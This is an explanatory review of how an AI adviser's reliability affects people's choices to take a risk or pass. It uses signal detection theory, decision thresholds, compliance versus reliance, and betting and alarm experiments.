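# How an AI's reliability affects people's decisions to take a risk or pass

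## Acting, passing and what it means for an AI to be reliable

People now make many decisions with an AI system that recommends an option and leaves the final choice to them. Often the choice is between taking a risk and holding back. For example, a person might have to decide before each of a series of basketball games whether to bet money on a team, with an AI recommending a bet or a pass each time. The AI is right more often than not, but the person cannot know beforehand when it will be wrong. Elder et al. (2022), in *Knowing When to Pass*, put people in this position and concluded that the AI's main value lay in its advice to pass.

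A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, a baggage screener deciding whether to open a suitcase and an engineer deciding whether to approve an AI's proposed change all choose between acting and passing. Acting means taking the risky option, and passing means declining it. People who use alarm systems face the same choice, except that the advice to pass comes as silence instead of a signal.

### Four ways a choice can turn out

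Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyze yes-or-no judgments on uncertain evidence, and it has a name for each of the bettor's four possible outcomes. Betting on the team is a hit if it wins and a false alarm if it loses. Passing is a miss if the team wins and a correct rejection if it loses. The same names apply to the AI's recommendations, so it matters whose outcomes are being counted. If the AI recommends betting on a game that the team loses, the AI's false alarm becomes the person's only if the person follows the recommendation.

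The two errors are seldom equally serious. A bettor loses the stake on a false alarm but only forgoes a gain on a miss. Misses are the more serious error when an AI checks pills in a pharmacy. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes false alarms there as minor disruptions and misses as possible dispensing errors.

Passing deserves separate study because it often produces no result that anyone can observe, while acting usually does. A bank sees which of its loans default, but it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Someone who follows bad advice to pass may therefore not notice the mistake for a long time, and a researcher who counts only actions will miss it too.

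### Two AIs with the same accuracy

An AI's reliability is the share of its recommendations that are correct in a stated task with a stated base rate. The base rate is the share of cases in which acting would be right, which here is the share of games that the team wins. Reliability is useful, but it doesn't distinguish between advice to act when passing would be right and advice to pass when acting would be right.

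Imagine that a team wins exactly half of the 260 games in a season. One AI has a strict setting and recommends a bet only when the evidence for a win is strong, while another has a lenient setting and accepts weaker evidence.

| | Strict AI | Lenient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a bet, team wins (hit) | 90 | 120 |
| Recommends a bet, team loses (false alarm) | 10 | 40 |
| Recommends a pass, team loses (correct rejection) | 120 | 90 |
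| Recommends a pass, team wins (miss) | 40 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations | 210 of 260 (81%) | 210 of 260 (81%) |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 100 (90%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Negative predictive value | 120 of 160 (75%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

Both AIs have a reliability of 81%, but they differ in predictive value, the chance that a particular recommendation is right. This is called positive predictive value for advice to act and negative predictive value for advice not to act. When the strict AI recommends a bet, the bettor can be fairly sure of it, but one in four of the games it recommends passing on would have been a win. When the lenient AI recommends a pass, the bettor can be fairly sure of it, but one in four of the bets it recommends would lose. The percentages come from an experiment in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, in which Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler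 gave students aids with these predictive values to search for a target digit in blurred images, half of which contained it.

If a win pays one unit and a loss costs one, a person who always follows the advice ends the season 80 units up with either AI. If a loss costs two units, they end 70 units up with the strict AI but only 40 with the lenient one. For this reason, designers often choose the mix of errors deliberately. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that systems that search sonar images for underwater mines, for example, run on a lenient setting because a missed mine is much worse than a false alarm.

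Predictive value also depends on the base rate, which is why a reliability figure means little without one. By Bayes' theorem,

positive predictive value = (H × p) / (H × p + F × (1 − p)),

where H is the AI's hit rate (the share of winning games on which it recommends a bet), F is its false-alarm rate (the share of losing games on which it does so) and p is the base rate. Now give the strict AI to someone who bets on a poor team that wins 130 games out of 1,300. The AI works exactly as before: it picks out 90 of the 130 wins and wrongly recommends a bet on one losing game in 13, which now comes to 90 games. Its reliability has gone up, from 81% to 90%. Yet its advice to bet is right only half the time, 90 times in 180. An AI that recommended a pass on every single game would also score 90%, and it would be of no use to anyone.

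### Compliance and reliance

Advice to act and advice to pass can differ so much in quality that it makes sense to measure people's responses to each separately. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance from reliance, a distinction that much of the research on alarms has used since. Compliance is following the AI when it recommends action, and reliance is following it when it recommends no action or stays silent.

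The simplest way to measure compliance and reliance is to count how often people follow each kind of advice. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measured compliance as the share of bags participants rejected when the aid reported a target, and reliance as the share they let through when it reported no target. A bettor with the strict AI might bet on 80 of the 100 games where it recommends a bet, and pass on 96 of the 160 where it recommends a pass. Compliance is then 80% and reliance 60%. A single figure for following the advice would be 68%, which would hide that the bettor treats the two kinds of advice differently and has some reason to, given the AI's predictive values.

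Most recent work on AI uses "reliance" to mean following advice of any kind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found several competing measures, nearly all of which ignore whether the advice was to act or to hold back. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, measures reliance by how often or how much people adjust their behaviour after they see the AI's advice. Such a measure registers nothing when the person's first judgment already agreed with the AI. If a study like this finds that reliance went up, people may have bet more, passed more, or both. That difference matters for questions about risk, so it is better to keep "reliance" for the narrow sense and use "following the advice" for the general case.

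The compound "overreliance" is harder to avoid. It means following wrong advice, whether the advice was to act or to pass. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* uses an older pair of terms from automation research, "misuse" for accepting incorrect advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice.

### Better informed or just bolder

Suppose a bettor without help bets on 60% of the games a team wins and 40% of those it loses. After a month with an AI, she bets on 75% of the wins. Whether the AI has helped her depends on the losses. If she now bets on only 25% of them, she has become better at telling good bets from bad ones. If she bets on 57% of them, she has only become bolder, and bets more often on wins and losses alike. Better-informed people and bolder people both act more often on good cases, but only the better-informed also act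 less often on bad ones.

Signal detection theory gives each kind of change its own number. Sensitivity, written d', is how well a person, or a person with an AI, tells good cases from bad ones. Response bias, written c, is how ready a person is to act, whatever their ability to tell cases apart. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

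c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H and F are now the person's own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a distance from 50% on the bell curve, in standard deviations. The person leans towards passing when c is positive and towards acting when it is negative. Our bettor starts with a d' of about 0.5 and a c of zero. If she becomes better informed, d' rises to about 1.35 and c stays at zero. If she instead becomes bolder, d' stays at 0.5 and c falls to about −0.4. How often she bets would be misleading on its own, because with equal numbers of wins and losses, the better-informed bettor places exactly as many bets as before.

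The AIs in the table each have a d' of 1.93, so they are equally good at telling wins from losses, and their values of c are about equally far from zero in opposite directions. In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan make a related point about diagnosis: raising accuracy and striking a reasonable balance between true cases found and false alarms are separate improvements that need separate methods.

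Models with similar accuracy can have very different biases. Dong and Hu's group tested whether language models call an external tool when a task warrants it. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on cases that called for the tool and accuracy on cases that did not), at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often when the task didn't call for it.

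Something similar happens when people take advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but they did differ in response bias (c), which a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed. Compared with people who worked alone, c was 0.19 lower for those who saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation, so both groups said yes on less evidence. People who could use the AI to explore the evidence but saw no recommendation did not differ significantly from those who worked alone. Each participant judged only 20 puzzles, so individual scores are rough, and the lack of a significant difference in accuracy does not show that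 the groups were equally accurate.

Response bias (c) also gives a better measure of compliance and reliance than a raw percentage, which includes bets that the person would have placed without the AI. Wiczorek and colleagues had participants do some of the task without the aid and used the c from those trials as a baseline. Compliance is the baseline c minus the c on trials where the aid signalled a target. Reliance is the c on trials where it signalled no target, minus the baseline c. A score of zero means that the advice did not change the person's readiness to act.

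Some researchers apply signal detection theory to the AI's advice rather than to the case itself. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity as how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and bias as how ready they are to accept advice at all. Across ten pooled datasets, people whose first judgment differed from the AI's switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. So they were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, and quite unwilling to take either. These results don't show whether people were inclined to act or to pass, because accepting advice can mean doing either.

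### Trust and calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, argue for distinguishing between trusting an AI and following it. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. That attitude can lead to an intention to act, and then to action, but other factors also affect what people do. A worker may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it is more trouble than it is worth. People also sometimes have to use a system that they do not much trust.

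In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants' ratings of their trust in an automated adviser had a correlation of 0.45 with how often they followed it. The square of that is about 0.2, so differences in trust accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in behaviour. Trust matters, but a questionnaire about it is a poor substitute for watching what people do. This is partly why the terms compliance and reliance are useful. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that they refer only to observable behaviour, whatever its cause.

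Calibration is the match between how often a person follows an AI and how often it is right. Lee and See apply the term to a person's trust rather than their behaviour. They call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Calibration of behaviour is easier to test, although the two rates need not be equal for the match to be good. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose people follow an AI 70% of the time when it is right in 60% of cases, and 72% of the time when it is right in 90%. They have hardly responded to a large improvement. An experiment with only one level of reliability could not have detected this, and might even have made these people look well calibrated.

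To find out whether people adjust to an AI's errors, researchers have to vary its reliability and record both when people act and when they pass. With a more reliable AI, people might act more or less often, choose better when to act, or both. Only better choices are certain to reduce both kinds of error, which are acting when it would be better to pass and passing when it would be better to act.

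## Theory: when imperfect advice should change a decision

How much a person should allow for an AI's errors depends on what they could gain or lose, what they already know and how often the AI is right. Decision theory combines these into a rule for when to act. Researchers can compare people's choices with this rule, which is more informative than measuring only how often people followed the advice.

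### The threshold for acting

Suppose that passing pays nothing, while acting brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if it fails. If the chance of success is p, acting is worth p × G − (1 − p) × L on average. This is more than zero when

p > L / (G + L).

A bettor who stands to win G or lose L should bet whenever the chance of a win is above L/(L + G). If she stands to win 10 or lose 5, this threshold is 5/15, or about 0.33. If she stands to win 5 or lose 10, it is about 0.67. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. It gets close to 1 when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

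Doctors know the same formula as the treatment threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced into medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). The benefit is the difference that treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and the harm is the difference it makes to one who does not. With G as the benefit and L as the harm, this is the formula above. The medical version also covers cases in which passing has consequences of its own, because the benefit is measured against what happens to a sick patient who is left untreated. The formula requires the probability and the stakes to be separate. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by the very event that treatment is meant to prevent, so the same event can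 be counted in both the probability and the stakes.

### How advice changes the odds

Advice should change a decision only if it moves the chance of success across the threshold. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of advice is how often the AI gives it when acting would succeed, divided by how often the AI gives it when acting would fail. The ratio is H/F for advice to act and (1 − H)/(1 − F) for advice to pass, where H is the AI's hit rate and F is its false-alarm rate. If the AI is right 85% of the time, both when acting would succeed and when it would fail, the ratio is 5.67 for advice to act and 0.18 for advice to pass. If it is right 65% of the time in both cases, the ratios are 1.86 and 0.54.

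Suppose a bettor knows only that the team wins half its games, and she wins 10 or loses 5 on each bet. Without an AI, she should bet on every game, since 0.50 is above her threshold of 0.33. Advice to bet raises the chance of a win to 0.85 with the 85% AI or 0.65 with the 65% AI, but she would have bet anyway. Advice to pass from the 85% AI lowers the chance to 0.15, so she should pass. The same advice from the 65% AI lowers it only to 0.35, so she should still bet.

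| Average earnings per round | Win 10 or lose 5 | Win 5 or lose 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always betting | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Always passing | 0 | 0 |
| Following the 85% AI | 3.875 | 1.375 |
| Following the 65% AI | 2.375 | −0.125 |

The bettor loses money by following the 65% AI, even though it is right more often than a coin toss. In the first game, she should follow an AI's advice to pass only if its reliability is above 67%. Improving the AI from 55% to 65% should therefore not affect her behaviour, but improving it from 65% to 70% should change what she does every time it recommends a pass. An experiment that compared only 55% with 65% would find no response to reliability, even in a perfectly rational bettor.

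When the gain and the loss are swapped, the bettor should pass on every game unless the 85% AI recommends a bet. She should ignore the 65% AI, because even when it recommends a bet, the chance of a win is just short of the 0.67 she needs to justify one. The 85% AI should therefore lead her to bet on half the games in both columns, which is less often than she would without advice in the first column and more often in the second.

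The stakes affect only her threshold for acting, while the AI's hit and false-alarm rates determine how far its advice should move her estimate. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) makes the same point using signal detection theory. In its example, a person and an alarm each have a sensitivity (d') of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The best cutoff for the person alone is −0.69, where lower values mean a greater readiness to act. With the alarm, the best cutoff falls to −1.32 after an alert and rises to 0.31 when there is none. Different stakes would shift the alert and no-alert cutoffs by the same amount.

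### When the bettor has a view of her own

Most people who take advice from an AI also know something themselves. Suppose the bettor, who stands to win 10 or lose 5, has read injury reports that the AI did not use and puts the chance of a win at 0.70. If the 85% AI advises her to pass, the chance falls to 0.29, and she should pass. If the 65% AI gives the same advice, the chance falls only to 0.56, and she should still bet.

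She should follow the 85% AI's recommendation when her own estimate is between 0.08 and 0.74. Above that range she should bet, and below it she should pass, whatever the AI recommends. For the 65% AI, the range is only 0.21 to 0.48. A more reliable AI should therefore determine more of her decisions, but she should still overrule it sometimes.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives a simpler rule, that a worker who disagrees with an AI should switch to its answer if her confidence in her own is lower than the AI's accuracy. This agrees with Bayes' rule when there are two options with equal stakes, but it can go wrong when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a bettor puts her chance of winning at 75%, and an AI that is 85% accurate advises her to pass. Under the rule, she should pass, because 75% is lower than 85%. But her chance of winning after the advice is still 35%, which is high enough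 that she should bet in the first game.

Combining two judges often helps less than one might expect. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a person and an alarm with a d' of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together at best. If the alarm has a d' of 2, the pair can reach 2.06, barely more than the alarm alone. Giving the advice the wrong weight can easily cancel gains this small. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give too much weight to useless aids and too little to good ones.

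### Why following in proportion is a mistake

Following an 85% accurate AI 85% of the time is called probability matching, and it lowers accuracy for anyone who has only the advice to go on. Such a person cannot tell which 15% of the recommendations are wrong, so they reject recommendations at random. They are right when they follow correct advice (0.85 × 0.85) or reject wrong advice (0.15 × 0.15), which comes to 74.5% of the time, compared with 85% if they always followed the advice. With a 65% accurate AI, matching gives 54.5% correct instead of 65%.

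In the first betting game, a person who matches the AI's reliability follows its advice that share of the time and does the opposite otherwise. With the 85% reliable AI, matching earns 3.09 a round on average, while always following the advice earns 3.875. With the 65% reliable AI, matching earns 1.59, while ignoring the advice and always betting earns 2.5.

Matching can look like good calibration, because people follow the AI's advice exactly as often as it is right. To test experimentally whether people really match, researchers have to look at which recommendations people rejected as well as how many. A bettor with good information of her own might also reject 15% of the advice from an AI that is 85% reliable, but mostly the advice that was wrong.

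### Predictive value and the two kinds of advice

Unusually, the AIs in the betting example recognize wins and losses equally well. More generally, a person with no other information should follow advice to act if the AI's positive predictive value is above L/(G + L), and advice to pass if its negative predictive value is above G/(G + L).

Meyer concluded from an analysis of this kind that compliance should depend only on positive predictive value and reliance only on negative predictive value. A person who learns that an alarm misses many fires should worry more when it is silent, but has no reason to respond less when it rings.

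The strict and lenient AIs described earlier are equally reliable, but which one is useful depends on the bettor's payoffs. If she wins 10 or loses 2, she should bet whenever her chance of winning is above the threshold of 0.17. One in four of the games that the strict AI recommends passing on would be a win, so she should bet on those too, and the strict AI is no use to her. The lenient AI's advice to pass is wrong only one time in ten, so she should follow it. If she instead wins 2 or loses 10, the threshold is 0.83. She should then follow the strict AI's advice to bet, which is right 90% of the time, but not the lenient AI's, which is right 75% of the time.

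The two predictive values are hard to vary separately. Suppose the strict AI produced 40 false alarms instead of 10 and still picked out 90 wins. Its positive predictive value would fall from 90% to 69%, but its negative predictive value would also fall, from 75% to 69%, because it would recommend passing on fewer of the losing games. Someone who then followed its pass recommendations less often would not necessarily be making a mistake. A fair test of Meyer's claim has to hold one value constant while changing the other, as Wiczorek and colleagues did in designing their aids.

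### Good decisions with bad outcomes

A bettor who makes perfect use of the 85% AI will still pass on some games that the team wins. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways of judging her reliance on the AI, where "reliance" has the general sense of following the advice. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice turned out to be correct, while strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

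Fok and Weld argue against judging a decision to follow advice by its outcome. They ask whether a patient who saw the best doctor in the world was wrong to do so just because the treatment failed. They also imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, judging by outcome means that following the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

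Researchers usually count it as overreliance when a person follows advice that turns out to be wrong. By this measure, a bettor who always follows the AI that is right 85% of the time overrelies in 15% of rounds, even though she is making the right decision each time. A measured rate of overreliance therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for a rational person with the same information.

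People can also get excellent outcome grades when they perform poorly. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but two people can always tell when it is right. They work through the remaining problems on their own, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 50%, so their overall accuracy is 82% and 55%. Both get nearly perfect outcome grades.

Strategy grading is also difficult because someone has to estimate how well the AI and the person are likely to do. That estimate depends on what the person knows. They may know only the AI's overall record, or they may recognize the kind of case in which it fails. They may also know that it rarely raises a false alarm, so they can accept its advice to act and check only its advice to pass. A person who badly misjudges their own accuracy relative to the AI's can follow the strategy faithfully and still do worse.

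### Following too often and following at the wrong times

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how well people choose between their own answer and an AI's. They record how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer differs from it. They then compare people's scores with what a rational decision-maker could have achieved by choosing between the same two answers.

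Suppose a bettor and an AI disagree on 100 games, with the same stakes on each side. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 home games, and the bettor is right on 70% of the 40 away games. Always following the AI gives 60 correct decisions, the best result from using one policy for every game. This is the framework's rational baseline. Following the AI on home games and her own judgment on away games gives 76 correct decisions, the rational benchmark. The difference of 16 is the most she can gain from choosing between them game by game.

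If she follows the AI on 70% of the home games and 70% of the away games, she gets 54 right, fewer than if she always followed it. If she followed it just as often, but on all the home games and only ten of the away games, she would get 72 right. She falls 22 short of the benchmark, 4 from following the AI too often and 18 from following it on the wrong games. Guo and colleagues call the first part reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, and divide both by the possible gain (here 16) so that different tasks can be compared.

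Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations had led participants to accept too much of its advice. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

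In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also using their judgments, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from combining the two. In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Making a prediction before seeing the AI's brought participants closer to the ideal rate of following the AI, but they became slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

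The size of the discrimination loss is less certain than its importance. When every case is different, researchers have to estimate the benchmark from the same answers they are evaluating, and the main analysis gives the ideal decision-maker more knowledge than anyone could have had. This probably makes people's discrimination look worse than it was. However, Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

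The distinction matters for improving results, because telling people how accurate the AI is may correct a general tendency to follow it too much or too little, but they need other information to recognize the cases where it fails. Discrimination matters less when the AI is a much better judge than the person. In the model of Berger and colleagues, people who accept most of the advice can do well even if they can barely tell correct advice from incorrect.

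### What the model takes for granted

All these calculations assume that people know how reliable the AI is. Douer and Meyer (2019) state in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that their model requires perfect rationality and perfect knowledge of the system. A single decision doesn't require perfect knowledge. A bettor who thinks it equally likely that an AI is right 85% or 65% of the time can treat it as a 75% AI. If it advises her to pass, the chance of a win is 0.25, so she should pass in the first game.

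She does worse if the AI's reliability varies from case to case and she knows only the average. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on home games and 60% on away games, and five games in seven are at home, so its overall reliability is 85%. When it recommends a pass on an away game, the chance of a win is still 0.40, and she should bet. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyzes what users should do if they can see the expected error on each task. They should use the AI's quick answer when that error is small, pay for a slower reasoning mode when the extra accuracy is worth the price, and abstain when even reasoning leaves too much error. In practice, users have only partial clues, such as confidence scores.

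*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) provides evidence that people do not update as the odds formula requires. In the study, 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after an AI recommended an answer. With a fixed likelihood ratio, advice should have less effect on people who are nearly certain. For example, the 85% AI's advice to pass should lower an estimate of 0.70 by 0.41, but one of 0.95 by only 0.18. But participants changed their estimates more when the AI contradicted a confident judgment than when they had been unsure.

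Some participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, so there is no single correct Bayesian answer to compare their decisions with. But the same pattern appeared among participants who had been told how accurate the AI was and how often it recommended each answer for each age group, so missing information about reliability can't be the whole explanation.

The odds formula also assumes that the person and the AI make their errors independently. If the bettor puts the chance of a win at 0.70 and the 85% AI recommends a bet, the formula raises that chance to 0.93. But if both judgments rest on the same injury reports, she has counted that evidence twice and will be too confident. Meyer and Kuchar note that people and aids often have overlapping information, so their own estimates of joint performance are probably too high.

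A person's own judgment may also change once an AI is available. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a rational person for whom gathering information is costly, and shows that advice can make the final decisions worse. To see how, suppose that in the first betting game an evening of research costs 1 and lets the bettor predict the result with 90% accuracy. Without an AI, the research is worthwhile because it earns her 4.25 a round, or 3.25 after the cost. With the 85% AI, she can earn 3.875 without doing any research. Researching as well would earn her 4.34, or 3.34 after the cost, so she stops researching. She is better off, but her decisions are now right 85% of the time instead of 90%. This would matter a great deal if someone else bore the consequences of her errors.

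The threshold assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average earnings. Someone who minds losing 5 as much as they would enjoy winning 10 has a threshold of 0.50 in the first game instead of 0.33. That person should follow the 65% AI's advice to pass, although a risk-neutral bettor should ignore it. Djulbegovic and colleagues build such preferences into the treatment threshold, so that if a patient gives twice as much weight to the harms of treatment, the probability of disease at which they should accept treatment doubles. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* replaces expected utility with regret theory, in which people also care about how the result compares with what the other choice would have brought. People who ignore good advice to bet may therefore be cautious about losses rather than responding poorly to the AI's reliability. To tell the two apart, an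 experimenter needs to know how they bet without the AI.

A worker's stakes may differ from her employer's. *Barriers to AI Adoption* considers workers whose evaluators can see when they take an AI's advice and mark them down for it. If the penalty is worth ten percentage points of accuracy, a worker who is between 75% and 85% sure of her own answer will overrule an AI that is right 85% of the time. This is the best choice for her, but her employer would get more correct answers if she took the AI's advice.

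## Experiments that separate advice to act from advice to hold back

Elder et al. varied the reliability of an AI that advised people on basketball bets, and counted separately how often people followed its advice to bet and its advice to pass. One group had a high-reliability AI, another had a low-reliability AI, and a third had none. Participants' pay depended on how well they did.

### Betting with a better AI

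People with the high-reliability AI made more accurate decisions and were better at telling wins from losses (d') than people with the low-reliability one. They also more often followed the AI's advice to pass. But Elder et al. found no effect of reliability on how often people followed advice to bet, or on their response bias (c). Having an AI improved performance but had little effect on how much risk people took.

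The rise in accuracy does not by itself mean that people adjusted to the better AI. Suppose a team wins 100 of 200 games. One AI is right on 65% of the wins and 65% of the losses, and another is right on 85% of each. These numbers and the rates in the table are invented.

| | 65% AI | 85% AI, people behave as before | 85% AI, people pass more on its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 80% | 80% | 80% |
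| Reliance | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Bets on wins | 66 | 74 | 71 |
| Bets on losses | 54 | 46 | 29 |
| Correct decisions | 56% | 64% | 71% |

About half of the improvement comes from the better advice itself, and the rest comes from people more often following the advice to pass.

The example is also a reason to be careful with the finding about response bias. People place 120 bets in the first column and 100 in the last, which raises c from about −0.26 to zero. If reliance rises and compliance stays the same, people must bet less often, unless the better AI also recommends more bets. So the participants may have become slightly more cautious without the experiment detecting it, or their compliance may have risen slightly too.

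Elder et al. link their result to the payoffs, which encouraged risk-taking. Like the bettor who stood to win 10 or lose 5, participants had good reason to bet even without advice, so only advice to pass could change the best decision.

This explains why compliance did not need to rise, but not why people rejected any recommended bets. They must have rejected some, because compliance in the low-reliability group was consistent with probability matching, which means rejecting part of an imperfect AI's advice. These payoffs gave people little reason to reject advice to bet. Elder et al. concluded that participants undervalued the AI's recommendations.

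In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported probability matching in people's responses to alarms. People answered alarms roughly in proportion to how often they were genuine, instead of answering all or none. The evidence for matching in the betting experiment is weaker. Elder et al. could compare the matching model with compliance and reliance for each of the two AIs, and only one of the four comparisons fitted. If compliance is the same with both AIs, it can match at most one of them. People who take 75% of all advice to bet will appear to match an AI whose advice to bet is right 75% of the time, but not one whose advice is right 90% of the time, even if they ignore both AIs' records.

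The payoffs favored betting throughout, so the experiment cannot show what people would have done if passing had been the better choice for someone without advice. It also varied the reliability of both kinds of advice together. People who passed more often might have noticed that the AI's advice to pass was good, or simply formed a high opinion of the AI overall. Researchers who study alarms had already tried to separate these two explanations by changing the quality of one kind of advice at a time.

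### Alarms that cry wolf and alarms that miss

If people responded to alarms as Meyer's analysis recommends, false alarms would reduce only their compliance and misses only their reliance.

An early experiment by Dixon and Wickens only partly fit this pattern. Pilots flew a simulated drone while an alarm helped them watch four gauges for failures. When the alarm missed more failures, only reliance declined, but when it gave more false alarms, both compliance and reliance appeared to decline. The statistical evidence was weak, partly because pilots encountered only two or three examples of the more common error.

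*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes a more sensitive test. In it, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while also watching a gauge. Reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic because the safe range changed on every trial. The gauge went out of range on half of the 80 trials. Some students had no help, and the others had an aid that spoke aloud when it detected a failure. One version of the aid was perfect. The other two were each right on 48 trials (60%), but one made only false alarms and the other only misses. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

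| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Negative predictive value | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Sensitivity of the student's decisions (d') | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a genuine alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
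| Agreed with a genuine alarm | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with a false alarm | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreed with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with a miss | – | – | – | 5% |

The aid that gave false alarms did more damage than the one that missed failures. Students using it were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid, and took more than twice as long to respond. Misses did not affect compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded as quickly as those with a perfect aid. They seem to have understood that its alarms were always genuine, even though it missed most failures.

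The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded an alarm. To check whether they did, Dixon and colleagues measured how well students controlled the joystick before any alarm or failure occurred. The average error was 243 with this aid, compared with 98 to 131 for students with a perfect aid or none. Dixon and colleagues inferred that the students kept looking at the gauge even while the aid was silent, and that the false alarms had therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance. The average error with the miss-prone aid was 182, which was not significantly different from 243.

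However, the students' decisions do not show the same loss of reliance. When the false-alarm-prone aid stayed silent on a trial without a failure, students agreed with it 92% of the time, almost exactly as often as students with a perfect aid. The comparison is rough because each student had only eight such trials, but it suggests that the false alarms changed where people looked more than what they decided. That is a loss of reliance if relying on the aid means not checking the gauge, but not if it means reporting no failure.

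The students also had a practical reason to start reading the gauge early. Their aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, and 32 of those alarms were false, so they could expect an alarm within seconds and expect to have to check it. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but pointed out that people who had prepared this way should have responded faster, and these students responded more slowly.

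### Aids that make both kinds of error

Few real alarms produce only false alarms or only misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that using such alarms in experiments might have produced the asymmetry between false alarms and misses, so they gave people aids that made both kinds of error. Their 60 students had two seconds to look for the digit 3 in each blurred image. Before each image, a red cue meant the aid had detected a 3, and a green cue meant it had not. The students gained ten points for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, and they learned after every image whether they had been right.

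In two of the four groups, the aid's green cue was right 90% of the time, while its red cue was right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Since the green cue was equally good in both, reliance should have been equal. In the other two groups, the red cue was right 90% of the time and the green cue was right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other, so compliance should have been equal.

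Compliance was indeed much the same whichever green cue people had, but reliance depended heavily on the quality of the red cue. People became clearly less ready to report a 3 after a green cue when the red cue was right 95% of the time, but showed no measurable reliance when it was right only 75% of the time. Response times followed the same pattern.

Students with the worse red cue made a large mistake by ignoring the green cue, which was correct nine times in ten. In signal detection theory, the best response to a cue that puts the odds at 9 to 1 against a target is to raise c by the natural logarithm of 9, divided by the person's d'. Students had a d' of about 1 before they used an aid, so they should have raised c by about 2.2. Those with the worse red cue did not measurably raise it.

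People's overall opinion of the aid can't by itself explain the results of both improvements. Improving the red cue raised the share of correct cues from 81% to 92%, so people might have relied on the aid more because they thought better of it. But improving the green cue raised overall reliability by just as much, and compliance did not change. With only 15 students in each group, a modest effect of misses on compliance could easily have gone undetected.

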